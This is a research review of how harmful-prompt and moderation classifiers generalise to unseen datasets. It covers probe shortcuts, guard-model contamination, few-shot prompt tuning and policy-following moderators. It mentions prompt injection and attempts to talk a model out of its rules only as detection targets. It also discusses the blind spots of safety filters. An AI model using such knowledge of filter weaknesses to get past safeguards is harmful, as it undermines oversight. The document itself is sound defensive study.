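Testing a classifier on data from a source it never saw gives a better idea of how it will do on a new forum. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on an unusually large collection of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Fomin trained the classifiers for a different safety task, detecting harmful requests and attempts to manipulate a language model.

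The classifiers are linear probes, like those that Kumar and colleagues used on images. Llama-3.1-8B reads a prompt, and the probe takes the model's activations, the vector h of 4,096 numbers that the last layer produces at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression turns it into a score:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets only the 4,096 weights in w and the constant b.

Fomin first scored the probe by ordinary cross-validation. He split all the prompts at random into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four, so every dataset supplied both training and test prompts. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, he merged two similar datasets, which left 17, then trained on 16 and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. He did the same with three other models.

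| Model | ROC-AUC, cross-validation | ROC-AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four models look equally good and nearly perfect in cross-validation, but the two Qwen models do much worse than the others on unfamiliar data. Size helps only up to a point. Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.910, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version.

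Results vary more between datasets than the averages suggest. For the six datasets with an official test split, Fomin compared accuracy on that split with accuracy when he left the whole dataset out of training. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points on one dataset and 25.4 on another. These figures are approximate because the two tests used different samples. Results also depend on the model. On one dataset left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

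Some of the gap between the ROC-AUC for left-out datasets and the ROC-AUC in cross-validation may come from shifted scores rather than bad ranking. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 probes before calculating the left-out figure, so it compares harmful prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If one probe gives consistently lower scores, the pooled ROC-AUC falls even if that probe ranks its own dataset perfectly. Pooling hardly affects the cross-validation figure, because its five probes train on nearly the same data.

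Ranking was worse on some datasets, though. Fomin calculated ROC-AUC separately for each of the six datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

### How a classifier learns where a text came from

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can label prompts from these 11 correctly by recognizing which dataset they came from. For example, all the prompts from Enron, a collection of company emails, are harmless. The probe was 99.2% accurate on held-out Enron emails when its training data included Enron, but wrongly flagged 17.4% of them when Enron was left out.

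The problem isn't limited to datasets with a single label. On five datasets with a reasonable share of both kinds of prompt, cross-validation accuracy averaged 12.5 points higher than accuracy when Fomin left the dataset out of training.

He looked for these cues in three ways. First, he trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, using the same activations as the safety probe. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when he used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, each meant to represent one concept. The activations clearly contain information about the source, but this doesn't prove that the safety probe uses it.

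The next measure looks at the safety classifier itself. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and let w_j^(−i) be its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is removed has a retention of 0.15, so most of its apparent value depended on that dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging on Llama from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

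Some shortcuts are hard to spot because they behave like real signs of an attack. Six of the 14 fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but lost most of their weight when one particular dataset was excluded. Removing all 14 barely changed ROC-AUC because other features replaced them, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Finally, he found the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset an example came from, and removed them before training the safety probe. This lowered the probe's accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy would have been expected to rise if information about the source were separate from information about harm. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another.

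Fomin concludes that the directions for source and harm partly overlap. But some overlap would exist even for a perfect safety probe, because in 11 of the 17 datasets all the prompts have the same label. Knowing whether a prompt is harmful therefore narrows down which dataset it came from, so removing everything that predicts the dataset must also remove some information about harm. The test would be cleaner if every dataset contained both harmful and harmless prompts.

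### Seven remedies that didn't work

Fomin tested seven standard ways of making a classifier depend less on its sources, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one in the table on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train features from which a second classifier can't tell the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 |
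| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Weight examples so that every type of attack counts equally | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Switch off the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of these remedies comes close to closing the 8.4-point gap. The gap is in ROC-AUC and the changes are in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable, but a gain of 0.7 points is small on either scale. The balancing result is not very informative, because the original probe already weighted the two classes equally. Fomin also didn't search exhaustively for good settings, and the first remedy's results were unstable from run to run.

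Having a similar dataset in training made far more difference. For the two datasets of direct harmful requests, the probe caught 71.1% of prompts on average when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when he left out both. Edman and colleagues' classifier may also have benefited from similar training data when they left out AMI18. For a forum with a new kind of abuse, the total size of the training set may matter less than whether any of it resembles that abuse.

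Testing a classifier on a dataset left out of training can still overstate how well it handles new data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the data had an exact copy in another dataset. All the copies were harmless prompts, so a probe tested on a held-out harmless dataset had sometimes trained on the same texts.

### What this means for prompt tuning

Like prompt tuning, Fomin's method trains very few values on top of a fixed language model. The probe has 4,097, and a ten-vector soft prompt for the same model would have 40,960. His results show that keeping the model fixed and training few values don't stop a classifier from relying on features specific to its training datasets, even with about 100,000 training examples. Training more values didn't help. A small neural network with about two million trained values, using the same activations, was 80.1% accurate on left-out datasets, compared with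 81.8% for the probe.

Prompt tuning also differs from probing because a soft prompt changes the model's features, while a probe can only weigh them. Adding a question about hostility to the input might make a prompt-tuned classifier rely more on the text's meaning and less on its format. But training rewards whatever separates the examples, so the question might not have this effect.

Drawing a small training set from a single source also removes the cue that Fomin's probes wrongly relied on. If all 80 examples come from one forum, the source is the same for harmful and harmless posts, so it can't predict the label. The cue returns if the developer takes harmful examples from one place and harmless ones from another, as in the ParlAI datasets. A forum that labels its own posts avoids this problem, but its classifier is trained on only one kind of text.

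Some evidence on toxic comments favours keeping the model fixed. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) compares linear probes on a frozen, very small BERT with full fine-tuning of the same model. It uses CivilComments, a set of forum comments in which mentions of groups such as Christians or gay people are misleadingly associated with the toxic label. The paper tracks overall accuracy and accuracy on the combination of group and label that the classifier handles worst. The probe with the best overall accuracy was also close to the best on that combination, whereas with full fine-tuning the two accuracies usually peaked at different times.

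This matters for a forum that has only its own labelled posts to decide when to stop training. With a frozen model, the stopping point chosen on those posts may also work well for posts about unfamiliar groups. However, the experiment changes the mix of comments rather than the dataset, and it doesn't include soft prompts.

### Guard models on new prompts

Guard models are trained on large, often undisclosed datasets, so it is hard to find test data that wasn't in their training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 percentage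 points.

Young suspects test-set contamination, meaning that the public prompts were in the guards' training data. A guard could then score well by recognising those prompts, and its public score would overstate how well it does on others. But the new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote them to test particular weaknesses, so even a guard trained on neither set could do worse on them. This experiment can't separate the two explanations. Someone would have to write new prompts that match the public ones in type and difficulty, or check whether the gap is smaller for guards released before the public datasets.

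The new set also has a larger share of harmful prompts, about 93% compared with 62% in the public set. A guard that misses some harmful prompts but rarely flags harmless ones will therefore have lower accuracy on the new set, even if its error rates on harmful and harmless prompts are the same on both sets. For example, a guard that catches 80% of harmful prompts and passes 99% of harmless ones would score 87% on the public set and 81% on the new one, a six-point gap nearly as large as Granite Guardian's.

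Qwen3Guard caught a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set than in the public set, so class balance can't explain its drop in accuracy. According to the study's totals, the public set has 800 harmful prompts and Qwen3Guard made 117 errors on the whole set, so it caught at least 85% of the harmful ones. The new set has 135 harmful prompts, and Qwen3Guard classified only 49 prompts correctly across the whole set, so it caught at most 36% of the harmful ones.

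With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Granite Guardian's gap is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance. Its overall accuracy was also under 80%, compared with 85.3% for Qwen3Guard, so a small gap doesn't make it the best guard.

Some apparent failures of classifiers trained on large datasets occur because the test uses a different labeling rule from the one the classifier learned. Fomin tested a DeBERTa detector from the company ProtectAI that had been trained on examples of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model processes. It caught none of the direct harmful requests. Those requests contain no hidden instructions, so more training data of the same kind wouldn't help the detector catch them.

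At the same false-positive rate of 3%, Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to recognise harmful conversations, caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests, while Fomin's probe caught 63.9%. The probe did better on attempts to talk a model out of its rules, catching 55.6% to Llama Guard's 28.9%. Fomin always left the tested dataset out of the probe's training data but couldn't do the same for Llama Guard, so some of the direct requests it caught may have been in its training data.

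### What would a fair comparison look like?

None of these studies shows how the size of the training set affects a prompt-tuned classifier's performance on new data. The large-data classifiers use different models, training methods and test sets from those of Mozes and colleagues, and any of these could account for a difference in scores. A fair comparison would train one base model with one tuning method on random samples of, say, 80, 800, 8,000 and 80,000 texts from the same source, then test every classifier on the same sets from other sources. It should also use the same validation data and learning-rate search for each classifier, since an undertrained classifier can look brittle.

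F1 also depends on how the threshold is chosen. When Fomin pooled his left-out datasets, F1 was 0.793 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.848 at 0.01. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. If one team tunes its threshold on the target data and another doesn't, the difference in F1 may have nothing to do with training data. Reporting both ROC-AUC and F1 at a threshold chosen on the source data would show how well each classifier ranks posts and how well it would work without new labels.

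The answer also depends on whether "less brittle" means a smaller loss or a better score on the target. Comparing only the losses can favor a classifier because it started with a lower score. Suppose a classifier trained on 80 examples has a ROC-AUC of 0.80 on its source and 0.72 on a new forum, while one trained on 80,000 has 0.92 and 0.78. The large-data classifier loses 14 points and the other only 8, but a moderator on the new forum should prefer the large-data one because it still scores higher there.

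*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) compares models' target scores at equal source scores. It trains each model on samples of different sizes, plots target score against source score, and interpolates between the measured points. It counts a model as more robust if its curve is higher. For safety classifiers, this method could show whether prompt tuning beats full fine-tuning on a new forum when both score equally well on the old one, even if one needs ten times as many labels to reach that score.

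BOSS, a 2023 collection of tests for language models on unfamiliar data, includes a suitable toxicity task. As *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) describes it, a model is trained on Civil Comments, then tested on an adversarial version of the same comments and two other datasets, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the BOSS test sets were chosen because they were unlike the training data and a baseline model did much worse on them. That makes BOSS useful for comparing classifiers, but a typical new forum would probably cause a smaller drop.

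No published study appears to have tested whether prompt-tuned safety classifiers hold up better on new datasets when they are trained on more data. *U-GIFT* (2025) trains RoBERTa on 20, 50 or 100 examples from Jigsaw, a large toxicity dataset, and tests it on three other datasets, but it doesn't use prompt tuning or include a large training set for comparison. Antypas and Camacho-Collados varied the size and diversity of their training data, but 12 of their 13 test sets came from the same sources as that data.

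Perspective API has been the usual large-data baseline in this field, but it closes at the end of 2026. According to its notice, new requests for access ended in February 2026, so only existing users can still run it. It was already of limited use for exact comparisons because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Google changed the model without giving researchers fixed versions to cite. Anyone who wants to include it in a future comparison has to score the test sets before it closes and publish the scores with the date of scoring.

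## How many new examples does it take to adapt to a new rule?

Even a very large training set contains nothing about a rule written after the set was collected. When a forum's new rule takes effect, the forum may have only a few posts that break it. These come from user reports or from testers trying to get past the filter, so the forum can't choose the most instructive ones. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested whether five such examples are enough, compared with the 80 that Mozes and colleagues used.

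### Five examples of a fifth rule

The model was again PaLM 62B. Balashankar and colleagues first trained all its weights on data for four rules, then gave it five random examples of a fifth rule. They repeated this with each rule as the new one, using five random samples each time.

One of the two datasets consists of Wikipedia comments that annotators marked as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards an identity group. The base model trained on 100,000 comments, none of which broke the new rule. At test time, the model predicts whether a comment fits the new rule, which is named in the question. The table gives ROC-AUC.

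| Method | Toxic | Obscene | Threat | Insult | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| In-context learning | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The other dataset, Social Chemistry 101, pairs a situation with an action, and the model rates the action on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Its "rules" are five areas of morality. The base model trained on 15,000 examples from each of four of these areas. The scores are average F1 in percent.

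| Method | Harm | Fairness | Betrayal | Degradation | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 31.0 | 24.5 | 23.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 31.1 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| In-context learning | 31.9 | 25.5 | 23.8 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Prompt tuning | 31.6 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| LoRA | 32.1 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.1 | 21.3 |

In Balashankar and colleagues' toxicity results, prompt tuning on five examples scores 0.02 to 0.08 higher than the unadapted model on all five rules, and LoRA scores 0.03 to 0.09 higher. The standard errors are 0.01 to 0.03, so chance probably doesn't explain most of these gains. Only full fine-tuning makes no difference. These results contradict Balashankar and colleagues' statement that no five-example method improves on the unadapted model.

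The claim fits Social Chemistry better. Prompt tuning gains less than a point on every rule there, although LoRA gains 5.6 points on degradation. The scores are also very low. If the average gives each of the five ratings equal weight, random guessing can reach an F1 of up to 20%, so the unadapted model may be no better than guessing on two of the rules.

The two datasets also test different things. In Social Chemistry, the question is the same for every rule and doesn't name the rule, and "bad" always means the same thing. A new "rule" mostly means new situations, so it is closer to a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), than to a change in what annotators count as bad.

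### Borrowing examples from the old rules

To improve on these results, Balashankar and colleagues propose DAPT, short for data augmentation plus prompt tuning. It has three steps:

1. Compare the five new examples with the labelled examples for the old rules.
2. Take the 100 old examples that are most similar, along with their labels.
3. Tune a soft prompt of 50 vectors on all 105 examples for 200 steps, keeping the fine-tuned PaLM fixed.

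The simplest measure of similarity treats each text as a list of word counts, leaving out common words such as "the". If a and b are the counts for two texts, their similarity is the cosine

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

"Man threatens wife" and "wife threatens man over money" share three words and get a score of about 0.87, although the roles are reversed. A measure based on sentence embeddings, which should capture more of the meaning, worked about equally well.

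The next table averages the scores over the five rules, using word counts to find similar examples.

| Examples used for adaptation | Toxicity, full fine-tuning | Toxicity, prompt tuning | Social Chemistry, full fine-tuning | Social Chemistry, prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| 5 new | 0.72 | 0.77 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| 5 new, 100 random old | – | – | – | 24.2 |
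| 5 new, 100 similar old | 0.82 | 0.89 | 31.5 | 37.4 |

Similar examples help both training methods, by about the same amount on toxicity. Random old examples add less than a point on Social Chemistry, so similarity matters there. The toxicity results don't include a comparison with random examples, so the gain there could come partly from having more labelled comments of any kind.

It's also unclear whether the method needs prompt tuning. LoRA had the best average of the five-example methods on both datasets, but Balashankar and colleagues didn't test it with the 100 borrowed examples.

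On Social Chemistry, the average F1 rises to 26.9 with 10 borrowed examples, 34.5 with 50 and 37.4 with 100. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds only half a point. A forum would still need a large labelled collection to borrow from and a model already trained on it, so the "five examples" are only the additional data needed for the new rule.

### Which five examples?

Balashankar and colleagues also picked the five Social Chemistry examples deliberately, using distances between text embeddings. The table again gives F1 averaged over the five rules.

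| How they chose the five | Prompt tuning | DAPT |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| Close to one another | 23.1 | 36.7 |
| Far from one another | 19.0 | 35.1 |
| Far from the old rules' examples | 22.2 | 34.6 |
| Close to the old rules' examples | 14.5 | 34.0 |

With plain prompt tuning, adapting on an unlucky set of examples can be worse than not adapting at all. On the harm rule, training on the five examples closest to the old data cut F1 from the unadapted model's 31.0 to 9.0. Repetition during training probably makes this worse. Each of the 200 steps uses 16 examples, so each of the five appears 640 times, and the soft prompt can easily fit their peculiarities. With 105 examples, each appears about 30 times.

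A forum has only one sample of five examples, so the spread between samples matters as much as the average. For prompt tuning on degradation, the paper reports a standard error of 2.8 points over five samples. Single samples therefore had a standard deviation of about 6 points, around an average of 16.8.

DAPT is much steadier, but the paper's description of it as "not sensitive" is too strong. Its average falls by up to 3.4 points, and its score on the harm rule falls from 38.4 to 32.7.

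### How new were the new rules?

The toxicity rules overlap heavily. Balashankar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between the toxic and obscene labels. Given how common each label is, this means about 94% of obscene comments are also toxic.

They cite gains on threats, which have a correlation of only 0.16 with toxicity, as evidence that DAPT doesn't depend entirely on overlap. But that correlation is low because threats are rare, with about 400 threats and 15,200 toxic comments among the 159,000 in the training data. Even if every threat were toxic, the correlation would be only about 0.15. Allowing for rounding, the reported figure is as high as it could be, so nearly all threats must also be toxic.

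A forum that already had a perfect classifier for toxic comments could use it to catch nearly all threats. It would wrongly flag about 9% of the other comments, giving a ROC-AUC of about 0.95. DAPT's best ROC-AUC on threats is 0.91. The unadapted model does far worse than the perfect classifier would, so DAPT does improve it, but we can infer little from this about rules that don't closely resemble any in the old data.

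DAPT's ROC-AUC was 0.86 to 0.92 on rules for which it had five examples, higher than the base model's 0.81 on rules it had trained on. The paper doesn't explain why the new rules should be easier.

DAPT's best F1 on Social Chemistry with 100 borrowed examples is 38.4. A classifier trained on all five rules reaches 53.2, so DAPT achieves roughly half the gain that the missing data would have provided.

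Neither dataset tests a new rule that contradicts an old one. Suppose a forum used to ban swearing and now allows it. The old posts most similar to five examples of permitted swearing would also contain swearing, but they would all be labelled harmful. DAPT would then train on up to 100 wrong labels and only five right ones. The forum would have to relabel the borrowed posts or leave them out.

### Starting from another task's soft prompt

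*SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) reuses old soft prompts rather than old examples, as DAPT does. It trains a soft prompt on a source task with plenty of data, then uses that prompt as the starting point for tuning on the target task.

Vu and colleagues report that first training the soft prompt on a related set of tasks raised T5-base's score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, by 10.1 points. Some of this gain came from longer training. With the same number of steps on the target task, the gain was 6.6 points, from 66.6 to 73.2. For T5 XXL, the reported gain was 2.4 points.

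Results depend on which source tasks the soft prompt was first trained on. Starting from one trained on common-sense reasoning tasks gave a SuperGLUE average of 64.0, lower than training a soft prompt from scratch. To avoid trying every source, Vu and colleagues briefly tune a soft prompt on the target task and compare it with saved soft prompts from the source tasks. Starting from the most similar one raised the average over ten small tasks from 74.7 to 76.7. Trying all 48 and keeping the best for each task gave 80.7. Similarity reliably predicted the benefit on only four of the ten tasks.

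The smallest of these target tasks, CommitmentBank (CB), has 250 examples, far more than five. Its score rose from 92.7 to 97.0 in the best case, but it has only 56 test items, so the gain amounts to two or three items.

### Adding unlabelled posts from the target

A forum with few labelled posts usually has many unlabelled ones. Guo, Li and Yu (2022), in *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation*, use unlabelled texts from the target domain in a method called OPTIMA. The method trains a soft prompt on labelled texts from the source domain and is designed to keep the classifier's predictions stable where source and target texts are similar.

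To do this, OPTIMA looks for a small change δ to the embeddings of each source text x. The change should alter the model's prediction as much as possible and also make the text look like a target text to a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the two datasets apart. With p for the soft prompt and f for the model's prediction, the search is

δ* = arg max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ KL( f(x, p) ‖ f(x + δ, p) ) + ℓ_adv(x + δ) ]

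KL measures how much the prediction changes, and ℓ_adv is high when the discriminator classifies the altered source text as target text. The limit ε keeps the alteration small. OPTIMA then updates the soft prompt so that the model labels x correctly and makes the same prediction for x + δ*.

Guo and colleagues tested this with T5-large (770 million parameters) on the paraphrase datasets MRPC and QQP and four inference datasets similar to XNLI, none of which are safety datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. "8" means eight labelled target examples per class for training and another eight per class for validation, and "0" means none. The "Instruction" column shows results for T5-large with a written instruction and no training.

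| Source to target | Instruction | Prompt tuning, 8 | Full fine-tuning, 8 | SPoT, 0 | SPoT, 8 | OPTIMA, 0 | OPTIMA, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC to QQP | 45.5 | 48.4 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| QQP to MRPC | 33.8 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 35.9 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| SNLI to MNLI | 41.7 | 33.4 | 35.6 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 78.4 |
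| MNLI to SICK | 37.1 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 51.8 | 72.9 | 55.2 | 74.8 |
| SNLI to SICK | 37.1 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 52.7 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 73.3 |
| MNLI to CB | 55.4 | 38.3 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 71.2 |
| SNLI to CB | 55.4 | 38.3 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 61.7 | 49.4 | 64.8 |

A soft prompt trained from scratch on eight examples per class performs poorly on nearly every task, and a related source dataset helps far more than those few labels. OPTIMA beats SPoT in every comparison, usually by two to six points. On MRPC, however, SPoT scores 68.7%, hardly better than always answering "yes", and OPTIMA scores only slightly better, at 71.2%.

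How much the new labels help depends on the dataset. In transfer between MNLI and SNLI, they add nothing. On SICK, 24 labelled examples raise both methods' scores by 17 to 21 points. SICK may have a different mix of answers, or its annotators may have applied the labels differently, which only labelled examples could reveal. For CB, Guo and colleagues found that texts in one class sometimes resemble a different class in the source data.

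Unlabelled posts can show a classifier how people on a forum write, but not which posts the moderators would remove. OPTIMA's first training stage uses only labels from the source, so it reinforces the old rule if the new forum has a different one.

### Moving the threshold

A forum can also leave the classifier as it is and change only the score at which it flags a post. The forum runs the classifier on a small sample of its own labelled posts, calculates F1 at every possible threshold and keeps the threshold with the highest F1. Suppose a sample of ten posts has three harmful ones, with scores of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.31, and the highest-scoring harmless posts get 0.33 and 0.20. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags nothing. At 0.30, it flags all three harmful posts and one harmless one, for an F1 of 0.86. At 0.34, it flags two harmful posts and no harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.80.

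A couple of posts account for the difference between the last two thresholds, which is typical of small samples. With ten harmful posts, a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If one post in a hundred is harmful, a random sample of 200 contains two harmful posts on average and none about 13% of the time.

Fewer labels are enough if only the share of harmful posts has changed. Let π_s be the share in the source and π_t the share in the target. If the scores were accurate probabilities on the source data, Bayes' theorem gives

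target odds = source odds × [π_t / (1 − π_t)] / [π_s / (1 − π_s)]

For a classifier trained on balanced data and used where a tenth of posts are harmful, this divides the odds that a post is harmful by nine. A post with an old score of 0.9 then has an even chance of being harmful, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The forum only has to estimate π_t. With 100 random posts, an estimate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, which would move the threshold by about 0.03 either way.

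Changing the threshold can make a large difference, as it did for Perspective API on the election tweets. But it doesn't change how a classifier ranks posts, so it can't raise ROC-AUC. The unadapted PaLM ranked posts poorly under new toxicity rules, with a ROC-AUC of 0.69 to 0.78, and no threshold would have produced the gains from prompt tuning or DAPT.

A new threshold also can't correct errors in opposite directions, such as being too lenient towards anti-Black posts and too harsh towards posts in African American English. To fix those, the forum would need new training examples or a classifier that can incorporate the rule in some other way.

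### Writing the rule into the instructions

A policy-reading model takes the rule as part of its input, so a new rule needs no training examples. One such model is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. It reasons about the developer's written policy before giving a verdict.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained models to do this with reinforcement learning. Their training data covered 167 policies from 19 sets, and the policies in the instructions varied from example to example. They rewarded the model for giving the right verdict and for naming the right policy. They then tested it on four datasets whose policies were not in the training data. The first five columns give verdict accuracy, and the last gives accuracy in naming the category of harm.

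| Model | OpenAI Moderation | HEx-PHI | T2T | Do-Not-Answer | Mean | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.7 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 79.1 | 89.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 87.7 | 77.6 | 93.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSPR | 83.4 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 85.3 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPR | 83.3 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 79.9 |

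"Untrained" here means without safety training by Li and colleagues. That training added only 0.4 points to the mean accuracy of the newer Qwen3-8B, and both Qwen models did worse on OpenAI Moderation after it. gpt-oss-safeguard is larger and was built for this task, but it had lower mean accuracy than Qwen3-8B, mainly because of its result on Do-Not-Answer.

The verdict scores overstate how well the models perform. On HEx-PHI, the accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with each other only if every item is harmful, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. Do-Not-Answer has so few harmful items that a model that flagged nothing would get roughly 90% to 95% accuracy. A model can also do well on both datasets by using a general idea of harm, without reading the policy.

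*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes that shortcut for images. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, shows a model the same image under different policies, including at least one that allows it and one that bans it. For example, a policy for medical education allows nudity in a medical context, while a strict family policy bans all nudity. The Policy Shift Score looks at every pair of cases with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct answers, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. It then averages the results over all groups of such cases. A model that ignores the policy scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25.

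These are the results in percent for policies kept out of Song and colleagues' training data:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 50.7 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.0 | 37.1 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
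| People | 90.0 | 91.1 | – |

Llama Guard 4 and the small Qwen model almost always give the same answer whatever the policy. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues built from that Qwen model, handles opposite cases best, but Gemini is more accurate overall. About half the items break the policy, so banning every image would get an F1 of about 67, the same as PolicyShiftGuard's. The model is more accurate than banning every image would be, but its accuracy is still 20 points below people's.

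PolicyShiftGuard was trained on nearly 7,000 examples, more than half of which pair an image with a policy that either allows or bans it. One term in the training loss requires the model's score for "ban" to be higher under the stricter policy by a set margin. Without this term, average F1 across familiar and new policies fell from 76.9 to 59.2. So a model may need thousands of examples to learn to follow a policy closely, even if it then needs none for each later policy. The benchmark covers only images, with policies in English, and adapting to new rules for text may be easier or harder.

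### Rules compared with examples

Two of the experiments above allow a direct comparison between stating a rule and tuning on a few examples. In Guo and colleagues' table, T5-large with an instruction does better than prompt tuning with eight examples per class on MNLI, SNLI and CB, but worse on QQP, MRPC and SICK. T5-large is a 2020-era model, and newer models follow instructions far better.

The toxicity experiment is closer to moderation. The unadapted PaLM's question already named the new rule, so the average gain of 0.05 in ROC-AUC from prompt tuning is what five examples added to a one-word rule. A full written policy might have added more than the examples did, but Balashankar and colleagues didn't try one. Conversely, the tests of GSPR and PolicyShiftGuard don't include a classifier tuned on a few examples of each new policy.

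### Sensitivity to wording

A poor wording of a written rule can lower accuracy, just as an unlucky set of five examples can. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, gave GPT-4o-mini the same moderation policy in several wordings and tested it on 2,115 requests for music playlists, labelled with the help of a platform's moderators. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version. Changing the file format, for example from plain text to JSON, also changed its accuracy.

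Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical overall accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%) but did well on different categories. A forum that compared only overall accuracy would not notice if an edit made its classifier better at spotting one kind of harm and worse at another.

Adding facts and examples to the policy over several versions raised average accuracy, although the wordy version had lowered it. Detail seems to help when it settles cases the rule left open, but not when it repeats the rule.

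In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that instructions can't guarantee how a model will behave. One reason is that the company behind the model may have given it instructions that take priority over the forum's. Posts can also contain text designed to override the policy. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these problems cause wrong decisions.

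A forum that relies on a written policy still needs labelled posts to test it. If accuracy on 100 posts is 80%, the standard error is 4 points, which is too large to detect most effects of changing the wording. The 80 examples that could train a soft prompt would therefore be a rather small test set for a written rule.
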